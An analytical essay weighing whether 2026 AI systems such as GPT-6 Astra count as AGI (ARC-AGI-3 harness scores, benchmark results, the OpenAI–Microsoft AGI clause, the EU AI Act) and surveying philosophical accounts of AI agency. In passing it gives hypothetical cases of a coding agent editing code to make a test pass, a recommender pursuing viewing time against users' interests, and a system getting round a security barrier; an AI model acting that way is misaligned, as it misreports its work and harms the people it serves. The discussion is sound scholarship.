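Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes the reply of Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus was right about the definitions, since neither Huang nor Brockman named a test that Astra had passed. But there is plenty of evidence about what Astra can do, and the commercial interests of the people citing it don't make it weaker.

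Astra is not narrow AI, because the tasks it can do are too varied. In OpenAI's demonstrations it formatted a legal contract, laid out a printed circuit board, built a 3D city scene and drafted a tax return, and it also helped to improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. The harder question is whether Astra and its successors match people across most cognitive tasks, since a system can be too broad to count as narrow and still fall short of that.

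### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

Much of the argument about Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of tests that began with Chollet's grid puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, defines AGI much as Chollet does, as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and nobody tells the player what the guards do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide on a goal and plan how to reach it.

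Before the launch, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding those who failed makes the comparison slightly harder for a machine. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, under the more favourable of two test conditions, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that it was wrong to expect machines to keep needing far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

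The result matters for Chollet's definition because each action in an unfamiliar game adds experience. But counting only these actions leaves out whatever Astra had already learned in training about mazes, grids and planning, which Chollet's formula would include. A person also brings years of experience to the game, so it is hard to say which had the greater advantage.

### Why Astra has two scores

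The test conditions differ in what Astra retains between moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. The software also condenses long conversations so that Astra can still use its earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

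| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score when it uses the adapter. The score varies widely with reasoning effort otherwise, and Astra does better with no extra reasoning than with a little. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the adapter and no extra reasoning beats Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less than the best standard run, about $19,000 against $26,000.

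OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's puzzlement at the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the official harness, no leading model had got past the first level of one game. Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its history.

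Many news reports, including The Next Web's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. This exaggerates the progress, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. So the harness explains a large part of Astra's best score, but the model itself was also far better at the games than Sol.

### Does the model or the whole system have to be general?

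ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. By contrast, Brockman says in his Stratechery interview that whether a system remembers things in its adjustable numbers or by writing them on a "scratchpad" is a detail, as long as the whole system can learn and adapt. Burnell and colleagues advise evaluating whole systems, which supports his view, but Hendrycks and colleagues would call at least some of these methods contortions that hide a missing ability.

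The adapter makes the comparison with humans fairer because it lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as the people who set the human baseline did. But the 99.9% result is no evidence that Astra can learn a job over several months, which is very different from remembering the last few hundred moves of a game.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter. This distinction should matter to a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned, though it probably would not matter to an employer.

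Evaluating a whole system makes sense only if the system has a boundary. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, gives an example. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. People who cite the proof as evidence that Astra is general are crediting it with another system's work. If that were allowed, a company could claim to have a general AI by listing everything its separate products can do.

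A harness is also limited to abilities that the model already has or that its tools supply. The adapter improved Astra's performance in the same games, but it would not help Deep Blue. It therefore seems best to attribute generality to a particular model in a particular harness, and to report both.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle whether a system is general, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations outside them. ARC Prize said at the test's launch that saturating it would not prove that a system was AGI, and in September it wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

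The foundation's annual contest gives another reason for caution. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. A team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. That is higher than Astra's score with the Standard harness, although the two may have faced different games. The winning system probably can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a tax return. As with chess, people may have found a more specialised way to pass a test that they thought would need general intelligence. The same report gives a score of 100% for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best systems under that condition.

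### Older tests and ordinary work

The AGI Society compared Astra with decades of proposed tests of general intelligence and found that researchers had never run many of them on Astra. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by its design. Overall, the society considers Astra's results evidence about several proposed components of general intelligence, but says that other components remain untested and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

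One item on the society's list is a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and is much more optimistic about AI progress. They agreed on ten tasks and appointed a panel of judges. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion thread on Physics Forums, describes four of the tasks as ones that an ordinary adult could do, two as requiring expert ability and four as testing the limits of the most proficient humans. It also quotes Marcus, who wrote shortly before Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

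Forrester, a research firm, objects that several of these tasks describe superintelligence. The arithmetic supports this, since a system that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would complete only six tasks. It would have to match the most proficient humans on two more to reach eight, so very few people would pass. Forrester adds that Marcus had helped to develop an easier standard, the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues, before turning to the bet. It concludes that a first, barely competent stage of AGI has arrived. But showing that this test is too hard doesn't show that Astra would pass a reasonable one. If Marcus is right that AI had completed none of the ten tasks, it had not completed even the four that ordinary adults can do.

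Astra's results on practical work are uneven. The AGI Society lists these scores, all of which OpenAI reported itself:

| Test | Kind of work | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work with typed computer commands | 57.9% |
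| AutomationBench | Office automation | 41.4% |

A person who could solve nearly every problem in a set of research mathematics would normally have little trouble with office software. Astra has the jagged profile that researchers had already seen in chatbots, but at a higher level. The percentages come without human scores, so they can't show exactly how far Astra falls short of people, and a competent office worker might also find some of these tests difficult. But they do show that success at the hardest intellectual work doesn't guarantee success at work that most people consider easier. Marcus had made this point before the release in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, which accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part must be true of the whole.

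The tasks in tests also tend to be tidier than those in real jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop, where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The podcast dates from July, so it doesn't cover Astra.

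Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, ran a more recent trial in November with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. He asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take twenty minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if MBA students had written it. However, he stopped before the business opened, and Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was only 20% to 40%. This is far from the $1 billion company in Fridman's question.

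Mollick also asked Fable for original research. Fable found that registrations of new companies in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, but that other records of business activity did not rise to match. Mollick thought the design was clever and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. When he asked for a website that would make a notoriously hard poetry course enjoyable, the first version was accurate but not enjoyable. Fable did not notice such problems itself, though it could fix them within minutes once he pointed them out.

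This is only Mollick's own experience, on tasks he chose. Still, the weakness he describes looks like poor metacognition, and Burnell and colleagues say good tests of metacognition are scarce. A system could therefore do extremely well on existing tests while having a serious weakness that they hardly measure. Mollick calls Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

Newer models have not improved evenly. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but in early December thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He continued to use mostly an older Claude model.

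### The verdict under each definition

The evidence supports different answers under different definitions. For several definitions, nobody appears to have published a result for any 2026 system.

| Definition | Verdict in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than an educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Yes | Aguilera Briones reached this verdict for weaker systems |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No published result | Nobody can compute the exact score, and there is no threshold |
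| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Undecided | Human-level efficiency in ARC-AGI-3, but not across all the skills people learn |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | Undecided | "Competent" is plausible, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published result | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025; the threshold is 100% |
| Cognitive profile (Burnell and colleagues) | No published result | The human comparison was still a plan |
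| OpenAI's charter | No, on present evidence | Nobody has shown that a system outperforms people at most valuable work |
| No threshold | No verdict | Critics reject the question |

The AI systems of 2026 clearly count as general only under the least demanding definition. "Many" cognitive tasks could be a small fraction of all of them, so a system can meet that definition and still be poor at most of what people do. The systems most clearly fail the charter's definition. Astra's scores on office work are too low to support a claim about most jobs, and most of the evidence concerns work at a computer. Brockman's remarks in September therefore did not show that Astra meets his own employer's published definition of AGI.

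In late November, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. His objection applies under Chollet's definition, which, as ARC Prize states it, covers any skill a human can acquire, including driving. It would not apply if "general" covered only what people can do at a desk. A defender of AI could fairly reply that teenagers learn to drive so efficiently because they have already spent 17 years learning how objects move, but the machine would still lack the skill.

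The leading systems of late 2026 are not narrow, but under most of the stricter definitions they have not been shown to be general either. The argument's first claim, that narrow AI differs from general AI, is therefore correct, but the two categories leave out the systems people argue about most. A system can fall short of AGI without being limited in the way Deep Blue was.

### Laws and contracts

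The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates these systems as "general-purpose AI models" without deciding whether they are AGI. The category covers models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition doesn't mention human ability, so models much weaker than Astra also qualify. Developers have to provide technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", such as evaluating and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

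The category applies to the model, so a regulator can use it without choosing between Astra's two scores. A regulator can also estimate training computation far more easily than it can settle what intelligence is, although computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. One weakness is that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). A company could use a more capable model internally, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes proof, before the Commission could evaluate it.

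OpenAI and Microsoft took the opposite approach and made a great deal of money depend on the word "AGI". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through the companies' statements. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely to settle when that had happened, and OpenAI had an interest in an early date. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement set the profit threshold of about $100 billion, which would have been easier to check.

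In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and remain the only cloud company to offer OpenAI's models through a programming interface. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

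They replaced these terms two months later. In matching statements of 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's statement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, since dates and a cap now set the limits that the definition used to set. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era a little over four months later, his words no longer affected what Microsoft could use or what OpenAI owed it.

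## What separates an agent from a tool?

The argument's second claim is that an AI system would need certain capabilities and infrastructure before it could act with real agency. Assessing that claim requires knowing what agency is and how to recognise it in a machine.

In ordinary speech, a tool is something people use for their own purposes, but people also use agents. A shepherd uses a sheepdog, and the dog still watches the flock, picks a direction and runs. An AI system could likewise be an agent that people use, so calling it "just a tool" doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

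Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that philosophers usually ask which of a person's movements are actions. Kicking a ball is an action, but the jerk of the knee when a doctor taps it is not. Because they assume that the person can act, they have mostly skipped the disputed question that AI raises, which is whether a machine can act at all. Wong describes two ways to investigate it. A researcher can judge from the machine's behaviour whether it is acting, as a field biologist would with an unfamiliar species. Or, like a physiologist, the researcher can find out what internal organisation allows known agents to act, then look for the same organisation in the machine. Accounts that rely on behaviour tend to count some current AI systems as agents, while those that require a particular kind of organisation mostly don't.

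### Interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people can often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer will do better by assuming it wants to capture their queen than by trying to read its code. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything that people can usefully and extensively predict in this way.

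Many people find this too generous, because it seems to make agency depend on who is looking. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency instead of its definition, just as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. For free will, he adds that the system must have alternatives to choose from and that its goals and beliefs must make a difference to what it does. Suppose a coding agent changes a line of code to make a test pass. If it had been told only to describe the bug, it would not have changed the line. If the same bug had appeared in a slightly different program, the agent would probably have made a similar change. The goal therefore explains the edit much better than the model's billions of parameters could. List doesn't say whether any particular system qualifies, but a coding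 agent seems to fit his criteria well.

List argues that people should attribute choice to a system only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description does. Without such a test, it is easy to attribute goals to too many things, such as a thermostat that "wants" the room to be at 20°C and "believes" that it is too cold. A mechanical description of a thermostat is adequate, and List thinks the same is true of a chess computer, which follows a fixed rule from each position to its next move. The chess case is less convincing. List concedes that stating the rule may require mentioning the objective that the program maximises, and then the goal is still part of the explanation. He also allows that a system could qualify if it is too complex for any other explanation to be practical, and nobody could have worked out Deep Blue's moves by hand.

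A deeper objection is that a useful description need not be true. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium at which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models are agents, arguing that they have no beliefs or desires and only reproduce patterns in text. The gap between useful and true is a particular problem for language models because people constantly express beliefs and desires in the text they write, so a good imitation of it would look like the work of an agent whether or not it was.

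List responds by citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate picture of the world could help a model predict text, so training might produce beliefs as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably track where places are and when events happened. If this is right, whether a model has beliefs is largely an empirical question. However, the evidence supports beliefs better than desires, since a system can represent the world accurately without wanting anything.

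### Causation

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues offer a test that depends less on interpretation. An agent's behaviour depends on the effects of its actions, so a researcher can change those effects and see whether the behaviour adapts. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because water makes his grass green. If somebody replaced the grass with a variety that needed less water, he would water it less.

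They represent this with a diagram. One part shows the sprinkler affecting the grass, and another shows Mr Jones's policy for watering and the rule for how the grass responds to water. An arrow from the grass's rule to his policy means that he would change his policy if the grass responded differently to water. Given the right variables and experiments, an algorithm can detect such arrows, so in principle researchers could discover agents without first deciding what looks like one.

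A thermostat shows what the test requires. Suppose it turns on the heater whenever the room is below 20°C. When it does so at 18°C, it has responded to the temperature, but it has not adapted in the relevant sense, because switching on has the same effect as before. Now suppose an electrician mixes up the wires, so that the "on" signal starts an air conditioner. At 18°C the thermostat still sends the signal, and it keeps sending it as the room cools to 16°C. Its rule now defeats its purpose, but the thermostat continues to follow it, whereas a person would notice and switch the machine off.

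Taken alone, the thermostat does not qualify as an agent. But an observer could also include the engineer who designed it. If the engineer had known that the signal would start an air conditioner, they would have reversed the rule. In this wider view, the thermostat's rule depends on its effects, but only because the engineer adapted it. MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and place the thermostat below a fish, and the fish below a human.

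AlphaFold would predict the same protein shape whatever biologists did with the prediction. If officials changed the rules of chess so that the checkmated player won, Deep Blue would keep seeking checkmate until its programmers intervened. A coding agent can adjust when its actions start to have different effects. If the command that runs its tests began deleting files instead, the harness would add the error messages to the model's input, and a capable model would probably stop requesting that command.

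The main difficulty, which MacDermott and colleagues accept, is that the verdict depends on which variables the researcher includes. If Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he could still walk around his garden. The same problem affects language models, whose weights are normally fixed during use but were adjusted during training according to the results. A researcher who includes training will find far more adaptation than one who looks only at one conversation. Anyone can check the result once the researcher has stated the variables, so the test isn't arbitrary, but two researchers could reach opposite verdicts on the same system without disagreeing about any fact. The test also doesn't settle whether the aim it identifies is the system's own.

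### Degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also thinks that agency comes in degrees, and describes each system by its position on five scales. A system is minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps to explain or predict its behaviour. It is highly goal-directed if it chooses actions by representing which outcomes they lead to and how good those outcomes would be, instead of repeating whatever has worked before. Autonomy begins with the ability to start acting without a prompt, and increases as the system relies more on learning and less on what its designers built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person carrying out the action.

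Planning is the ability to coordinate decisions over time. Dung counts a system as planning only if it has learned that some things are worth doing for the sake of others. The last scale is acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them.

Dung gives brief verdicts on chess engines, calculators and ChatGPT. His criteria suggest roughly these scores for the four systems:

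| | Deep Blue | AlphaFold | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High, but only in chess | None or minimal | Minimal | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Low | None | None | Moderate |
| Efficacy | Low | None | None | Moderate |
| Planning | None | None | Low | Moderate |
| Acting for reasons | None | None | Disputed | Disputed |

Deep Blue is highly goal-directed because it chose moves by comparing the positions they could lead to. Its autonomy is low because, although it could play a whole game without further instructions, it relied heavily on chess knowledge that people had given it. Its efficacy is low because its moves affected only a game. Dung gives it no credit for planning, although it looked many moves ahead, because engineers built the search into it and he thinks hard-wired behaviour isn't flexible enough to count. He does give credit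 to AlphaGo, which learned much of its skill at Go through training. This distinction is the least convincing part of his account, since two programs could look equally far ahead and choose the same moves, yet only one would count as planning.

AlphaFold returns a prediction and stops. In this it resembles a pocket calculator, which Dung says has no goals because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. But he also says that we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. By the same reasoning, AlphaFold could have the goal of predicting protein structures accurately. Whether it has a goal matters because Dung holds that a system without any goal-directedness is not an agent.

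The chatbot waits for a prompt, and a person has to act on what it writes. It can write a plan with fifty steps, but it cannot carry what it learns in one conversation into the next, which limits its own planning. Even with the same model, the coding agent scores higher on autonomy because the harness keeps starting the next step, although a person still starts the task. It also scores higher on efficacy because the harness carries out the model's requests. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is some reason to credit the agent with planning too, though only experiments can show how much it plans.

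Dung reserves high efficacy for systems that act on the physical world without help or monitoring, and gives systems in virtual environments a low score. That seems too strict for software. An agent that can transfer money or shut down a server can affect people far more than most robots, so "moderate" is a fairer score for the coding agent.

It is harder to say whether either system acts for reasons. Both can list considerations for and against an action and revise the list when criticised, which looks like reflection. But the considerations they list may not be what caused their output. Dung suggests that researchers examine a system's internal representations as well as its verbal reasoning.

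A different choice of scales would produce a different profile. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight scales, including embodiment, flexibility and coherence over time. He applies them to a video recommender that has learned to maximise viewing time, which scores high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy and very low on embodiment. He concludes that modern AI systems are neither traditional tools nor full agents. Dung defends his own list mainly by its usefulness, which is a good defence of a research tool but won't persuade someone who thinks that agency essentially requires a body.

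Crook's example also shows a danger in judging agency by appearances. People recognise agents largely by cues such as a body and movement that starts by itself. The recommender has neither, so a user may not notice that it is skilfully pursuing a goal that conflicts with one of theirs, such as getting to bed on time.

### Life-like organisation

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for even minimal agency, which Popa quotes in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. An agent must be distinguishable from its environment (individuality), do something by itself in that environment (interactional asymmetry), and do so according to a goal or norm (normativity).

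A bacterium satisfies all three conditions. It maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. It swims toward food instead of drifting. Food is good for the bacterium, whether or not anyone has given it the goal of eating, because it will fall apart without food.

Whether an AI system counts as an agent depends on how strictly one reads the conditions. Popa thinks some AI systems satisfy them well enough to have minimal agency. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, applied similar criteria at the 2026 symposium and found rudimentary versions of each. A learning program has a boundary, affects its environment and aims for reward, but its designers draw the boundary and specify the reward. Barandiaran himself reads the conditions more strictly. According to Facal, he told the symposium that genuine agents actively maintain themselves and that outcomes matter to them.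 Language models don't meet this standard, so he described current AI as a form of intelligence without agency. For example, a coding agent is no worse off if its tests fail, and it does nothing to keep its own computer running.

Dung would object to any account that ruled out artificial agents because of their origin or material, since an AI system that functioned exactly like a person would surely be an agent. Barandiaran's conditions don't strictly rule out artificial agents, because a machine that had to maintain itself might meet them. A more serious problem for these conditions is that people sometimes act against their own survival. A hunger striker's goal may be more clearly her own than almost any other goal she has, yet pursuing it threatens the organisation that, on Barandiaran's account, makes her an agent. A defender could answer that only a being with something to lose can make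 such a sacrifice. That may be true, but it makes self-maintenance an explanation of where goals first came from and leaves open whether every later goal has to serve it.

### Commitment

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot be morally responsible because they cannot commit themselves to anything. Someone who makes a promise understands that she has taken on an obligation. If she breaks the promise, she can recognise the failure and answer for it. Keshet thinks this requires mental states that mean something to her, and the ability to regard her actions as her own. A thermometer that reads 22°C has neither. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken.

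A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software then usually selects one partly at random. Suppose somebody asks whether to accept a job, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. If they ask a hundred times, about forty answers will begin with "no", but it would be odd to say that the model changed its mind forty times. Keshet argues that randomness makes the answers vary but doesn't make the model their author. He thinks the same is true of models that write out their reasoning or compare several candidate answers, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, and don't recognise the reasons as reasons.

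Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But the software can also be set to pick the most probable fragment every time, and this wouldn't make the model any more or less of an agent. His argument therefore has to rest on the claim that such a computation cannot involve commitment. He supports this claim partly with Searle's Chinese room argument, which philosophers still dispute. List would add that a description of a person's neurons doesn't mention promises either, although people make them. Keshet replies that behaving like a committed agent is not enough to make a system's states meaningful to it. He may be right, but he gives no test an outsider could use to tell when a system's states are meaningful to it.

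His description of training is also incomplete for current systems. He says that models learn to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in their training. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own sampled attempts. Success at tasks, as well as the statistics of human language, has therefore shaped the model's behaviour, though this doesn't show that it makes commitments.

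Moral responsibility is a higher standard than agency. List thinks great apes plausibly choose and control their actions, even though nobody should hold them morally responsible. A coding agent could therefore be an agent even if Keshet is right that it is never to blame for anything.

### Are an AI system's goals borrowed?

Popa accepts that AI systems can pursue goals by themselves and even set sub-goals, but argues that the main goals belong to people. She imagines software that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn which messages are warning signs, but it looks for them because its designers wanted people in distress to seek help. A coding agent fits this description. It may open a file to find a bug, but it is looking for the bug because a user asked it to.

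One reply is that people didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and their upbringing shaped much of the rest. The philosopher Jeff Sebo warned the 2026 symposium against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are also products of biology and socialisation. List similarly argues that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that formed their character.

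Popa contrasts biological goals, which come from nature and nurture, with an AI system's goals, which designers set for a purpose. The difference is real, but it doesn't seem to determine who owns a goal. People breed and train sheepdogs to herd, yet the dogs seem to want to herd. If parents plan before their daughter is born that she will become a violinist, and she still loves playing at thirty, the ambition is hers.

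What the violinist can do with her ambition now probably matters more than where it came from. She can reconsider it, give it up, or keep it when her parents want her to stop. A coding agent's goal depends much more directly on other people. If the user replaces "fix the bug" with "remove the feature", a well-behaved agent will immediately drop the old goal and pursue the new one. No one can replace the violinist's ambition with a single instruction. The borrowed-goals objection is therefore stronger when it is about who controls the goals today than when it is about their origin.

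Even so, it doesn't cover every goal an AI system might have. Training gives a model tendencies that persist across conversations and that a user may be unable to remove by asking. Developers may not have intended all of these tendencies. Crook notes that the objective they write down mathematically can differ from the one they had in mind. If a system reliably pursued something that neither its developers nor its users wanted, it would be strange to call that goal theirs.

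Popa treats cases like this as failures of design. One of her examples is a robot toy that learns to run around a flat to entertain a child and accidentally injures the child. The toy served its intended purpose but violated a safety norm that its designers should have built in. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, which is her main concern. But someone can be responsible for an action whose goal was not their own. If a dog bites a visitor, for example, its owner may be responsible even though the goal was the dog's.

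The accounts imply quite different standards for a goal of the system's own:

| Account | A goal is the system's own if... | Does a coding agent have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation (List) | It explains the system's behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description | Probably, while it is working |
| Causation (MacDermott and colleagues) | The system would change its behaviour to keep achieving it | Yes, within a task |
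| Degrees (Dung) | The system developed it through learning, or can reflect on it and endorse it | Partly |
| Life-like organisation (Barandiaran) | It matters to a system that maintains itself | No |
| Commitment (Keshet) | The system takes it on as a commitment and can answer for it | No |
| Borrowed goals (Popa) | The system sets it for itself, and not as a step toward people's goals | No |

Popa's standard may be impossible for any machine to meet. She considers artificial life forms that can reproduce, and concludes that the research project's goals would explain even their offspring. If a human purpose at the start is enough to make all of a system's later goals borrowed, no extra capability or infrastructure could give it goals of its own. Barandiaran's standard is demanding, but a machine that had to keep itself going might meet it. A coding agent already has much of what the standards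 of List and of MacDermott and colleagues require. People can therefore agree on everything a coding agent does and still disagree about whether it has met the preconditions for real agency.

### Does agency require consciousness?

A being is conscious, as the term is used here, if it has subjective experiences. One reason to think agency requires consciousness is that a goal seems to be someone's own only if success or failure matters to them, and it is hard to see how anything could matter to a being that feels nothing. Keshet comes close to this view when he requires states that are meaningful to the system itself and cites the lack of evidence for a first-person perspective, but he doesn't make consciousness an explicit condition.

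List and Dung both separate agency from consciousness. List appeals to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. It would still pursue goals and choose between options. A being could also have experiences without being able to choose or control anything. The zombie example shows at most that agency and consciousness are different ideas, and some philosophers, including Dennett, deny that zombies make sense. Dung leaves consciousness out for a more practical reason. Consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, and agency would be equally hard if it depended on consciousness. This is a good reason to choose a definition, but it isn't evidence that agents can be unconscious. Dung leaves open the possibility that some forms of agency will turn out to need experience.

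Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, told the symposium that consciousness is not necessary for the forms of agency that matter in many questions of safety and governance. A system that finds a way around a security barrier has the same effect on its victims whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness could matter a great deal, however, to whether people wrong a system by frustrating its goals.

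### Is the agent the model, the running instance or the whole system?

The phrase "coding agent" can refer to a model, to one run of that model on a particular task, or to the model together with its harness. Two people may use the same model at once, one to negotiate a contract for the buyer and the other to negotiate it for the seller. If the model is the agent, it has opposite goals at the same time. It seems more natural to say that there are two agents, one for each run, using the same model.

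Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that even these agents are hard to identify. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent during a run, persist from one run to another, and have a reasonably consistent description. Language models make all of this difficult because they keep no record between requests, can answer the same question differently, and may behave differently after a slight rewording of the input. Adding the earlier conversation to the input helps, but shortening or rearranging that conversation may cause the system to lose or reverse a previous decision.

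This is convincing for a model used alone, since one question and one answer give an observer very little to identify an agent by. It is less convincing for a coding agent, because the harness stores the instructions, files and notes that the model doesn't retain. People with severe amnesia also depend on notes, and a company remains the same company when its staff change. Perrier and Bennett explain the company's continuity by stable institutions such as the law. A harness could also provide some stability, even if the law never treated an AI system as a person. List also attributes choice to the whole AI system, just as people attribute a decision to a person rather than to her brain.

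The whole-system answer also has awkward consequences. Suppose a company replaces the model halfway through a month-long project, and the new model continues from the old one's notes. The goal and the records are the same, but the abilities and tendencies may be different. Or suppose the company copies the notes and starts two runs from them. Both runs continue the original task, but they can't both be the original agent.

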